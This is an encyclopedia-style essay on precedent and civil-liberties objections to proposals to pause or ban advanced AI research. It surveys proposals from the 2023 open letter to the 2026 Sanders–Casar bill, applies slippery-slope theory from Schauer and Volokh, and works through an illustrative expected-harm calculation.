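# Slippery-slope objections to halting AI research

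## What the proposals to halt AI research would stop

Proposals to halt advanced artificial intelligence (AI) ask laboratories or governments to stop some part of the work, temporarily or permanently, because it might end in catastrophe. Scientists, campaigners, legislators and a few heads of AI companies have made such proposals since 2023. Many opponents dispute the danger. Others take no position on the danger but object to the halt itself. They argue that stopping one science on a forecast of harm makes it easier to stop the next on a weaker forecast (the precedent objection). They also argue that a state able to enforce the halt would have unacceptable power over inquiry, publication and computing (the civil-liberties objection). Defenders of a halt usually answer that a threat to human survival differs in kind from other fears, so a halt justified by it does not justify halts elsewhere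 (the special-case reply). Those who give this reply often add that governments already control dangerous research and science has continued.

The precedent and civil-liberties objections apply just as much to a halt that worked perfectly and that China had joined. If anything, the civil-liberties objection is stronger against a halt that works, because somebody must be enforcing it. Both are separate from the familiar argument that a halt would fail or help China, which concerns whether a halt would achieve its purpose. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that the prospect of China pressing on while the United States slows down has been one of the central arguments against sweeping restrictions.

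### Superintelligence and existential risk

Most of the proposals target superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Several leading companies have said they intend to build it within the coming decade, according to the text accompanying a 2025 statement against it, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. There is no agreed test for superintelligence, so legislators have written their own definitions. A bill now before the US Congress would count any system able to destroy or disempower humanity as superintelligent, whatever its other abilities.

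An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) list economic upheaval, war, new biological weapons and police-state surveillance among the dangers of advanced AI, and judge that humanity could probably survive all of them. They put AI capable of permanently taking power from humans in a separate class. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for a halt, and other experts rate the danger lower. Their distinction still matters because the special-case reply covers only the danger of AI takeover, so a halt meant to protect jobs would need a different defence.

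### Research, development and deployment

The phrase "AI research" runs together three activities that a law can treat quite differently.

Research in the narrow sense is the search for methods, such as a new design for a network or a cheaper way to train one. Researchers write up their ideas as papers and code, which anyone with the skill can then use. Development is the making of a particular model. Engineers run enormous amounts of data through a network on thousands of specialised chips, adjusting the network's internal numbers until it performs well. This takes place in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. The arithmetic involved can be counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), so a regulator can set a training threshold, an amount of computation above which it monitors or forbids a run. Deployment is putting the finished model to use, whether by releasing it to the public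 or by using it inside the company that made it.

A rule on deployment resembles the approval of medicines, while a rule on development is closer to the control of an industrial plant. The civil-liberties objection is strongest against a rule on research, because such a rule limits what people may investigate and tell one another. Someone who says "stop AI research" but means "do not release this model until an inspector has seen it" is asking for far less than a halt to research.

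Halts also differ in how they bind developers. The mildest form is voluntary restraint, which binds only those who agree to it, for as long as they agree. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, quotes such conditional promises from three companies: Meta would "stop development", OpenAI would "halt further development" and Anthropic would "pause the scaling" of its models if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. A company can rewrite its own promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026. The news outlet Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had given up its commitment to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards.

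Withdrawing government funding reaches further, because everyone who depended on the money has to stop or find another funder, though the work stays lawful. This has a strong effect in a field that depends on public grants. But private companies pay for most frontier AI (the most capable systems at any given time), so cutting grants would barely affect it, and none of the main proposals relies on doing so.

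Licensing forbids anyone to do the work without permission. A licensing system is normally a permanent control under which work continues, and it becomes a halt only when the authority refuses every application or does not yet exist. Criminal prohibition goes furthest, because it applies even to people who take no public money and would never have applied for a licence, and it punishes violations with prison.

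How long a halt lasts is a separate matter from how it is imposed. A pause is a halt meant to end on a set date or when stated conditions are met, while a ban is a legal prohibition with no set end. Campaigners use these words loosely, and several proposals worded as prohibitions are actually pauses.

### The main proposals

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023. More than 1,000 business leaders, scientists and engineers signed it. They asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. This short, verifiable pause would have stopped development but not research, and it is the most modest halt proposed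 in any of the well-known texts. The laboratories carried on, and models well beyond GPT-4 are now in everyday use, so the letter is mostly of historical interest.

The Future of Life Institute also published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until two conditions are met. The institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* says that scientists must broadly agree that superintelligence will be developed safely and kept under control, and that the public must strongly support going ahead. The prohibition is therefore a pause, though possibly a very long one, because it could be lifted. The statement doesn't specify who would enforce it or decide when scientists had reached a consensus. According to thezvi, the institute's own polling found 64% in agreement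 and 5% in favour of the status quo. These figures deserve some caution because the institute was also campaigning for the prohibition.

MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 describes one form such a prohibition could take. The United States and China would lead a coalition headed by an executive council. The coalition would forbid training runs above a fixed amount of computation, locate and monitor the world's AI chips, and restrict research into better algorithms, because these would let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Existing models would stay in use. Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could escalate to other ways of disrupting a forbidden project. Scher and colleagues think the halt could last decades. The conditions they suggest for ending it include a field of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems reliably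 pursue the aims their makers intend) with a years-long record of success. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which he announced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (Noor, *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*). The bill would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres, the buildings that hold the chips, but would not directly restrict papers or training runs. It would cover any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, and also sites above 20 megawatts with very dense power supply or liquid cooling. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas and carry out inspections, and the Secretary of Commerce would have to block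 exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws.

The moratorium in S. 4214 would end only after Congress passed laws meeting a long list of demands and expressly terminated it. One demand is federal approval of AI products before release, partly for the sake of "the future of humanity". The others include sharing AI's economic gains with workers, stable electricity bills, no added harm to the climate, a local veto over new sites, no subsidies and union jobs. These may be good policies, but they make the bill very hard to defend with the special-case reply, because the halt would continue after the survival question was settled if, for instance, Congress had not yet settled the labour standards.

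The heads of some AI companies have asked for less than a halt. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September 2026, two months after an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". He wanted developers to pace their advances in capability, and, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him. The news agency ANI reported that month that the essay set out three steps: independent evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Because this restraint is voluntary and would only slow development, a critic can consistently accept Amodei's essay and reject a statutory halt.

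The most far-reaching American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which combines two different kinds of halt. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced it on 3 September 2026. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day.

Proposed US legislation would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI. The ban would also cover systems with any of several "precursor" traits. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version of the pause would generally apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a figure that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Nobody could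 train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one not yet released, until the department was fully staffed and had made the required safety rules. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that licensing would then replace the pause, and companies would need authorisation to develop advanced models and approval to deploy them.

Under the ban proposed by Sanders and Casar, people who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, a term that Sanders's office compares to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could be barred from the industry for ten years, and companies could lose their authorisation to operate, which the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty". Casar has said that he does not want to stop all AI, and he told reporters that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs from it (Roll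 Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

| Proposal | What it would stop | How long | Who enforces it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Laboratories, or governments if they refuse | The end of the agreed period |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Open | Nobody named | Scientific consensus and public support |
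| MIRI draft agreement, November 2025 | Large training runs; research towards superintelligence | Potentially decades | A coalition led by the US and China | Success in alignment research, with controls on misuse |
| S. 4214, March 2026 | Building and upgrading AI data centres | Open | US Departments of Energy and Commerce | Laws on safety, jobs and local effects, with an express termination |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Nothing outright; slower gains in capability | Open | The companies, with outside evaluators | No halt to end |
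| S. 5493, the ban | Superintelligence and systems with "precursor" traits | Permanent | New Department of AI, with criminal penalties | Repeal |
| S. 5493, the pause | Training, modifying or newly deploying advanced models | Open | New Department of AI, with criminal penalties | A fully staffed department and safety rules |

Only MIRI's draft would directly restrict research itself. The others would restrict models, buildings or the pace of work, though a ban on developing certain systems would also influence what researchers study. Only the superintelligence clause of S. 5493 is a ban in the strict sense. The pause in the same bill is unusual for a temporary measure because its length depends on how fast the government hires. A president hostile to the new department could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty.

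### Where the bills stand after the November 2026 elections

Neither version of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has left committee. The Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which also received S. 4214, and the House bill went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. All three bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

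The next Congress would be friendlier to these proposals. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, and a day later Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the original sponsors, called for the party to put a pause and a superintelligence ban at the top of its agenda. Voters across the country also approved bans or restrictions on data centres, NPR (2026) reported. But as Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* points out, the anger at data centres comes largely from electricity prices, noise and other local effects, so those votes should not be counted as support for halting AI research. The measures will also take time to affect computing capacity. One of NPR's hosts cited an analysis by the newsletter SemiAnalysis, which found little risk to the capacity due in 2027, much of it already built, and expected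 the real fight to be over capacity due in 2028.

In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed starting with a smaller measure, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems. He thought it might attract Republican votes. Asked how it would work, he pointed back to the September bill, according to the libertarian magazine Reason, which opposes that bill. Representative Ro Khanna of California has planned a similar measure, the Human Control Over AI Act. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes it as a ban on self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties. Such bills are narrower than a general pause, but they would restrict some of both research and development. A laboratory could still look for better methods and train large models, but it could not hand that work over to its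 own AI. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported a parallel bill in Britain.

President Donald Trump opposes these proposals. On 14 September he rejected calls for further federal regulation and dismissed warnings of catastrophe as a "HOAX". A week later he said at the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He seems to have meant AI in general, since he renamed the whole technology "super intelligence" in the same speech. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release, though it includes some national security measures. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that since June developers have been able to voluntarily share frontier models with the government before releasing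 them. Trump's term runs until January 2029, and if he vetoed a halt, Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him.

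## The precedent objection: how one halt could lead to others

The precedent objection is that stopping AI would make later, less justified halts more likely. Many critics of these proposals argue instead that halting AI would itself be a mistake, because the danger is speculative or the lost benefits are too large. They could be right even if no government ever halted another science. Among the best-known opponents of a halt, the investor Peter Thiel comes closest to predicting outright that one halt would lead to less justified ones.

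### What the critics have argued

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, wrote in a December 2025 op-ed that calls to ban superintelligence rest on speculation. According to ITIF, he prefers incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems to a law "outlawing the advancement of knowledge itself", and he warned that nations that restrict inquiry fall behind. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* quotes him describing AI as "knowledge applied through computation". This view explains why he treats a ban on a kind of machine as a ban on a kind of knowledge.

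Castro's response to the Sanders–Casar bill, ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026), is more conventional. He calls the ban a "profound mistake" that would sacrifice medical breakthroughs and give China a strategic advantage. He doesn't predict a second ban there or in December. But his December principle could support such a prediction, since a legislature that may outlaw one branch of knowledge has no obvious reason to stop there.

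Critics of the 2023 pause letter mostly argued the same way. In R Street's *Stop the AI Pause*, Brent Orrell, Adam Thierer and Chris Meserole objected that a pause would delay medical and energy research and weaken democracies against China. They thought civil rights law, consumer protection and product recalls could already deal with most of the harms. In *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, Bailey (2023) pointed out to readers of *Reason* that earlier predictions of doom had been badly wrong. Bertrand Russell had put the odds at three to one against humanity surviving the twentieth century, and the biologist Paul Ehrlich had predicted that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s.

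Bailey used this list to cast doubt on the fears about AI, but it does more for the precedent objection. If a frightening forecast from eminent people were enough to stop a science, governments would have had grounds to stop a good deal of science already. (The list has one built-in bias: nobody survives to record an extinction forecast that came true.)

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared the proposed pause to past opposition to the printing press. In an April 2023 conversation with the AI researcher Andrew Ng, transcribed as *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, he called the delay "a new wave of obscurantism". He said that the Catholic Church had resisted the press, and that the Ottoman Empire had stopped it for fear of unorthodox thought and become an intellectual backwater. He has continued to use the comparison, most recently in a keynote at the UN's Open Source Week,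 which *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) transcribes.

LeCun's printing press story is about how much harm a single halt can do when it stops a tool for thinking. He did not claim that the Ottoman ban on printing led to other bans. He also accepts regulation of products, and he objects only to regulating research and development. Ng went further and endorsed the containment rules that biologists adopted for recombinant DNA in 1975, arguing that an escaped pathogen was a realistic danger and an escaped AI was not. Since he approves of that restraint, he can't believe that every restraint on science leads to others.

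Thiel told an audience in San Francisco in September 2025 that the Antichrist of this century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", and he argued that people who want limits on technology risk bringing about global totalitarian rule, according to AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025). Lonsdale's *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* quotes him as saying that people's default answer to every existential risk is "one-world governance". Anyone who wants to govern the world therefore has a reason to talk constantly about catastrophe.

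Thiel and Sam Wolfe developed the argument in a 2026 essay for the religious journal First Things. According to *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), they think climate activists and AI safety researchers are unwittingly building what a later ruler, the Antichrist, would need, including worldwide treaties and coordinated AI moratoriums. Lichtenberg objects that this Antichrist looks just like the people who want to regulate Thiel, whose fortune depends partly on light regulation, and that nobody can debate a policy in good faith once its supporters count as servants of the Antichrist. Both objections seem fair, but neither refutes the underlying claim that well-meaning people can build an institution and lose control of it. However, that claim doesn't explain the steps by which they would lose control.

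### The argument in full

Stated with its steps, the precedent objection runs as follows.

1. A halt to AI research would establish that a government may stop a line of research because experts forecast a catastrophe, before any catastrophe has happened.
2. Experts in other fields also forecast catastrophes and will go on doing so, often wrongly.
3. After an AI halt, some voters, legislators or judges would support halting another field when they would otherwise have opposed it.
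4. Some of these additional halts would do more harm than good.
5. The expected harm from them is greater than the net benefit of halting AI.
6. Governments should therefore not halt AI research, even if the halt would be worthwhile on its own.

Premise 2 is hard to deny, and premise 4 follows fairly easily from it. Defenders of a halt usually attack premise 1, arguing that the halt would set a much narrower precedent. Premise 3 makes this a slippery-slope argument, and it is a prediction about political behaviour.

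The argument depends most on premise 5, which gets the least attention. Someone who rejects it can still accept that a halt to AI needs a larger benefit to make up for the added risk. This weaker conclusion is much easier to defend.

### When a slippery-slope argument is sound

A slippery-slope argument need only claim that one step makes another more likely, as the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman point out in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*. Evidence can support or undermine that claim. Critical-thinking textbooks usually list the slippery slope as a fallacy, and many examples deserve the label, typically because they treat a chain of possible events as a certainty.

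The standard modern analysis of the argument is the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's 1985 article *Slippery Slopes*. Schauer distinguished the case being decided now (the "instant case") from the feared later one (the "danger case"). Someone making a true slippery-slope argument concedes that the instant case is acceptable on its own and that it differs from the danger case. Castro, Bailey and LeCun think the instant case is already bad, so by this test they are not making slippery-slope arguments.

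Conceding that AI differs from the next science makes the argument look weak, because a legislature could then halt one and leave the other alone. The law professor Eugene Volokh answered this point in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). He defines a slippery slope as any situation in which decision A, which you might find appealing, materially raises the probability that others will bring about decision B, which you oppose. The people who can see the difference between halting AI and halting virology may not be the people who vote on virology in 2040. For Volokh, whether a principled line exists matters less than whether later voters, legislators and judges will draw it.

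*Where do slippery slopes live* (Stancu, 2026) summarises the philosopher Douglas Walton's 1992 classification of slippery-slope arguments. Walton sorted them by what moves people from one step to the next, which can be precedent, causal mechanisms, vague concepts, or a mixture of all three. An argument from precedent fails if the two cases differ in a way that later decision-makers will respect, while a causal argument fails if the evidence for one of its links is weak.

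*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the American bill from Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". This is vague, because there is no natural boundary between a broad range and one that is slightly too narrow. Legislatures can still draw a line, as they do for speed limits and ages of consent, which have no natural boundaries either. The sensible worry is that officials will have a lot of room to move an arbitrary line.

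### How one halt could make the next more likely

One should not expect a first step to lead to further ones by default. In one of Volokh's examples, 30% of voters want no change, 40% want a moderate measure, and 30% want an extreme one. The moderates join the radicals to pass the moderate measure, then join the traditionalists to block the extreme one, so the law stays where the moderates want it. For the law to go further, the first decision has to change what the next step costs, what people believe, what courts will accept, or who has political power.

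Volokh's clearest mechanism is cost. He imagines a vote on street cameras in which 20% of the public want none, 20% want cameras whose tapes the police soon wipe, and 60% want cameras with face recognition and permanent archives. Of those who favour cameras, 30% think them too expensive, so full surveillance fails with 42% of the vote while the modest scheme passes with 56%. Once the government has paid for the cameras, the objection about expense disappears and full surveillance wins with 60%, though nobody has changed their mind about privacy. The 20% who wanted only the modest scheme have helped to bring about full surveillance, the option they liked least.

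A halt to AI would involve a similar investment. The department proposed in the Sanders–Casar bill would have staff who know how to review a model and which companies to watch. Voters who would never have paid for such a department to police medium-sized models might let it do so once it existed. Volokh advises asking what information, tools, experience and legal powers a measure would give the government, and what else these would make easier. An AI halt would mostly make further restrictions on AI easier. A register of specialised chips, for example, would not help officials find a gene-synthesis laboratory. Their experience might carry over better, particularly under MIRI's draft agreement, because officials who had learned to restrict research on algorithms could try the same method on biology papers.

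The cost mechanism therefore strongly supports the prediction of more AI restrictions. It gives much weaker support to the prediction of halts across science, which is the one the precedent objection usually makes.

A related mechanism begins when people break the first law. Volokh supposes that marijuana is legal and that changing the law takes 55% of the vote. A strictly enforced ban would get 50% and fail, while a laxly enforced one would pass with 60%. But 20% of all voters oppose any ban and dislike contempt for the law even more. When users flout the lax ban, these voters switch sides, and strict enforcement passes with 60%. An AI halt could easily go the same way. If a company trained a forbidden model in secret, people who had opposed the halt might still demand that the government enforce it with inspections and searches they would have rejected at the outset. Here too, restrictions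 on computing would tighten before they spread to other fields.

If a halt to AI research led to halts in other sciences, it would most likely do so by changing people's attitudes. Most people lack the time to work out what they think of every policy, so they take existing law as some evidence of what is right. Volokh gives the example of a 1979 US Supreme Court ruling that allowed police to record, without a warrant, the numbers a person dialled. When Congress debated similar tracking of internet use in the USA Patriot Act 22 years later, both sides mostly assumed that the ruling had been correct and argued about whether web pages were like telephone numbers. Similarly, people debating a halt to some branch of biology in the 2040s might assume that the AI halt had been proper and argue about whether the new danger was similar enough.

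Much would then depend on which justification people remembered. Volokh gives the example of a camera that photographs drivers who run red lights, which could be justified on the principle that the government may photograph people who are breaking traffic law, or that it may record anything that happens in public. Similarly, people could remember an AI halt as showing that governments may stop a technology that its own makers say they might not be able to control and that could kill everyone, or that governments may stop research that worries scientists. People forget the debates over a law while the statute remains, and a bill with mixed aims makes the looser reading more likely. This is a further reason to worry about S. 4214, which includes conditions on electricity bills and union jobs.

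Volokh conjectures that slides of this kind are more likely when the question is complex, so that voters defer to experts, and when the public trusts the institution that made the first decision. This is awkward for supporters of a halt, because broad scientific and public support would make it a far more persuasive precedent. A law that passed narrowly, over the objections of a president who calls the danger a hoax, would carry little moral authority in the next debate.

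Legal analogy works differently, because judges have to give reasons. A court that upheld an AI halt would have to state a ground, and that ground might cover other fields. Lawyers defending the halt could always offer a narrower ground, but later judges who find the distinction unconvincing may feel bound to treat like cases alike and extend the ruling. Courts also draw inferences from statutes. In *Baker v. State*, Vermont's supreme court required the state to give same-sex couples most of the benefits of marriage, and relied partly on laws the legislature had passed on adoption, discrimination and hate crimes. People had earlier dismissed the warning that a hate-crime law would help lead to gay marriage as "arrant nonsense". Volokh thinks *Baker* showed that the warning was well founded, whatever one thinks of the result.

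A halt could also change who has political influence. Volokh notes that burdensome gun registration might discourage people from buying guns and so reduce the number of voters who oppose gun control. A long halt would probably reduce the number of frontier AI laboratories, which fund much of the lobbying against restrictions, while the new department's employees would have an interest in keeping it. But companies whose existing models stayed on sale might come to like a rule that kept newer competitors out, and they would then defend the halt without wanting it to spread. Biologists and chemists would keep whatever influence they had before.

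A victory can give a movement momentum by making it look strong. Legislators and donors may conclude that it is winning and become more receptive to its next proposal. Voters who fear this often judge a modest bill by its sponsors, a habit that Volokh calls the "ad hominem heuristic" and defends as reasonable for people with little time. Casar's proposed "skinny bill" against self-improving AI is an obvious target for such suspicion, because he has already shown in the September bill how much further he wants to go. This suspicion can defeat good measures. As The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage* explains, adopting measure A alone may be best for society, yet A loses because some of its natural supporters fear it will lead to measure B.

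Small changes, finally, can add up because nobody finds any one of them worth a fight. A ban on superintelligence is too large to pass without a fight, but later adjustments to it might. A yearly revision that cut the House bill's training threshold from 10²⁵ operations to 8 × 10²⁴ would hardly make the news. Officials' assurances that a measure will go no further offer little protection. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope Arguments* recounts that in September 1993 a member of the Princeton Regional Health Commission, defending a measure on minors' access to cigarette machines, said there was no "slippery slope" to a total ban on smoking in public places. The commission later enacted a ban that covered restaurants and taverns. This doesn't prove that the first measure caused the second, since attitudes to smoking were hardening almost everywhere and Princeton might have passed the ban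 anyway.

### Experiments on moving boundaries

Psychologists have tested one part of this account, the idea that accepting one case changes how people classify the next. Adam Corner, Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford reported two experiments in a conference paper, *The Slippery Slope Argument* (2006), and a fuller series in a 2011 journal article.

In the first 2006 experiment, 60 psychology students at Cardiff University read short slippery-slope arguments on four topics, including identity cards and voluntary euthanasia, and rated how convincing each was from 0 to 10. The researchers varied whether the text described a plausible route to the feared outcome and whether that outcome was very bad or only moderately bad. Both factors clearly affected the ratings, which were highest when the outcome was both likely and very bad, and lowest when it was neither. This is roughly how a rational person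 should treat a warning, so it counts against the textbook view that people who accept such arguments have simply been fooled.

The second experiment dealt with the boundary. Another 60 students read about an imaginary dispute in Finland over which areas deserved protection as places of outstanding natural beauty. An area qualified if it had an unusually high number of large animal species, but the threshold was unspecified. Students learned that areas with 224 and 259 species qualified and that areas with 114 and 149 did not. The test case was an area with 179 species.

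The researchers varied only one fact among the students who had to classify the test case. Half learned that an area with 194 species had qualified for protection, and the other half learned that an area with 218 had. The test case was 30 species away from the nearest rejected area. It was 15 away from the 194-species area, but more than 30 away from the 218-species area. In the first group, 11 of 15 students said the test case should qualify, compared with none of the 15 in the second.

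The remaining 30 students rated the argument that the authorities should not protect the area with 194 (or 218) species because they would then end up protecting the one with 179. The average rating was 4 when the first area had 194 species and 2.6 when it had 218. So the students found the argument more persuasive in the situation where other students did extend the category.

*The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2011) confirmed the effect of probability and again found that arguments were stronger when people put similar items in the same category. In a further, correlational experiment, people's confidence in their own classifications predicted how strong they found the argument, and this relationship varied with how similar the two ends of the slope were.

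These are small studies of students with no stake in Finnish wildlife, and the cases differed along one numerical scale. Political cases differ in many ways at once, and people often already have firm opinions about them. *And the Next Thing You Know* (Anderson et al., 2025) also notes evidence that the speaker's characteristics affect how persuasive a slippery-slope argument seems. Even so, the result suggests that accepting a halt to AI research would make people more willing to accept halts to similar technologies, with much less effect on dissimilar ones. If people class AI as something that might kill everyone, the similar technologies are engineered pathogens and perhaps a few others, but a very large number count as similar if people class it as a new technology that experts worry about.

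### Weighing the added risk

Suppose someone fears that halting AI would lead to an unjustified halt of some useful branch of biology. For that to happen, a scare about biology would have to produce a serious bill, Congress would have to pass it, and the courts would have to let it stand. The probabilities below are invented to show how the calculation works, and each one assumes that the previous step has happened.

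| Step | If the US halts AI | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| A scare produces a serious bill | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Congress passes it | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| The courts let it stand | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| All three (multiplied) | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Each new link in a chain of events lowers the probability of the whole, but objectors who tell a vivid story tend to make the chain seem more plausible with each link they add. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps corrects this mistake. Here the whole chain has only a 12% chance of running to the end, even though the last step has an 80% chance.

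But 12% is still the wrong number to hold against the AI halt. Congress might halt biology even if it had left AI alone, and in this example the chance of that is 6%. The AI halt is responsible only for the difference:

P(later halt given an AI halt) − P(later halt without one) = 0.12 − 0.06 = 0.06.

The expected harm from the precedent is this difference multiplied by the harm of the later halt. If the unjustified halt to biology would do 100 units of harm, the AI halt carries an extra 6 units of expected harm. If the AI halt alone would do 40 units of good, after subtracting the benefits lost by stopping the research, it still does 34 units of good with the extra harm included, and the objection fails. If it would do only 5 units of good, the extra harm outweighs them and the halt is a bad policy.

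The objection therefore changes the conclusion only for people who would otherwise think a halt is slightly better than no halt. It is unnecessary for Castro, who thinks a halt would be harmful anyway, and 6 units are trivial to someone who thinks a halt would substantially reduce the chance of human extinction. Thiel's version avoids this limit because the harm he fears is comparable to extinction. If the slide could end in a permanent world tyranny, even a very small increase in the probability of that outcome would matter a great deal, and each side would be asking the other to take an unlikely catastrophe seriously.

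The same reasoning applies to the expected number of later halts when several are possible. The difference can also be negative. An expensive and pointless AI halt might discredit halts for a generation and so protect other sciences from them. Nobody has measured the difference for AI. The best available evidence is the history of earlier halts, though no one can directly observe what would have happened without them.

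### Inaction as a precedent

Schauer observed that the opponent of a slippery-slope argument can usually construct another one running the opposite way. That is easy to do here. Leaders of AI companies have warned publicly that their product might be catastrophic but have kept building it. If governments let them, the next industry with a dangerous product can point to AI and ask for the same treatment. Volokh's mechanisms apply equally in this direction: people take what is legal as a sign of what is acceptable, an industry left alone grows richer and more influential, and each new model is only a little more capable than the last. Several of his own examples are slippery slopes towards more freedom, including the gradual extension of free-speech protection from political advocacy to entertainment.

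A compulsory halt would set a stronger precedent than a decision not to halt, though defenders of a halt sometimes treat the two as equal. Governments rarely intervene in research, so people learn little from one more decision not to. A compulsory halt to a major science would be unusual, and unusual decisions attract more attention and imitation. Defenders have a stronger reply if they describe the inaction more exactly, because it would be nearly as unusual for a government to accept that a technology might end humanity and then do nothing about it. A government that disbelieves the warnings, as the present US administration does, sets no such precedent.

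### Harsher controls after a disaster

The other reply concerns how governments act when they are frightened. Orrell, Thierer and Meserole want new rules to follow actual problems rather than anticipated ones, and Bailey wants developers to learn by trial and error. That is good advice when the errors are small, but after a large one, a legislature would write the rules in a panic. Congress took up the Patriot Act's internet-tracking powers in the wake of the September 11 attacks, which was a poor time to decide the limits of surveillance. A defender of research might therefore prefer a limited halt now to whatever Congress would pass in the week after an AI system had killed thousands of people.

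In the worked example, this reply raises the second column, the probability of harsh restrictions without a halt. Recent events support the view that this probability is not close to zero. Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* reports that when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from it, which forced the company to disable both Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos. The administration opposes any statutory halt, but it took working models out of use with powers it already had.

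The reply has two weaknesses. It only covers disasters that leave a functioning government behind, so it doesn't apply to extinction, which is the main reason for wanting a halt. It also depends on an early halt preventing the disaster or at least making the response milder. If the disaster came anyway, perhaps from a secret project or another country, the government would already have an AI department, a register of chips and trained inspectors, which would make emergency powers quicker to impose and easier to enforce. Thiel's fear is most plausible in this case, because the officials who used this apparatus in the emergency need not share the intentions of those who built it.

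## The civil-liberties objection: the state deciding what may be studied

A halt to AI research could violate people's rights as soon as it took effect, even if it never led to another halt. The civil-liberties objection is that the state would forbid people to investigate certain questions and to publish what they had found, and would have to watch them to enforce either prohibition.

A law can provoke one of these complaints without the others. A government could ban an experiment while letting anyone write about it, or permit research while keeping the results secret. It could also limit the size of training runs by inspecting data centres, without reading any papers. MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, provokes all three. It would require governments to prevent prohibited research and forbid them to assist it by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. Research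 on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay lawful. But an international body could redefine what counts as restricted, and the restrictions might spread to approaches that nobody has yet made to work, such as brain-inspired designs. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments may wish to explore extending the concept of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and defend it here only as a necessity.

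### Research as speech and as conduct

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids Congress from abridging the freedom of speech. In research, arguing about a method and writing up results are speech, while running an experiment is conduct, which the government can regulate much more freely. AI research is hard to divide this way because researchers test ideas by writing code. Other people can read the same code to learn how a method works, and a machine can run it to carry the method out.

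In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine how US courts might treat restrictions on AI. They compare AI software to a skyscraper's plans, which communicate ideas between architects and engineers but do not exempt the building's lift shafts and fire exits from regulation. Both think the restrictions they analyse are sound policy, and Scher works at MIRI, so their doubts about whether a restriction would survive in court deserve more weight than their confidence that it would.

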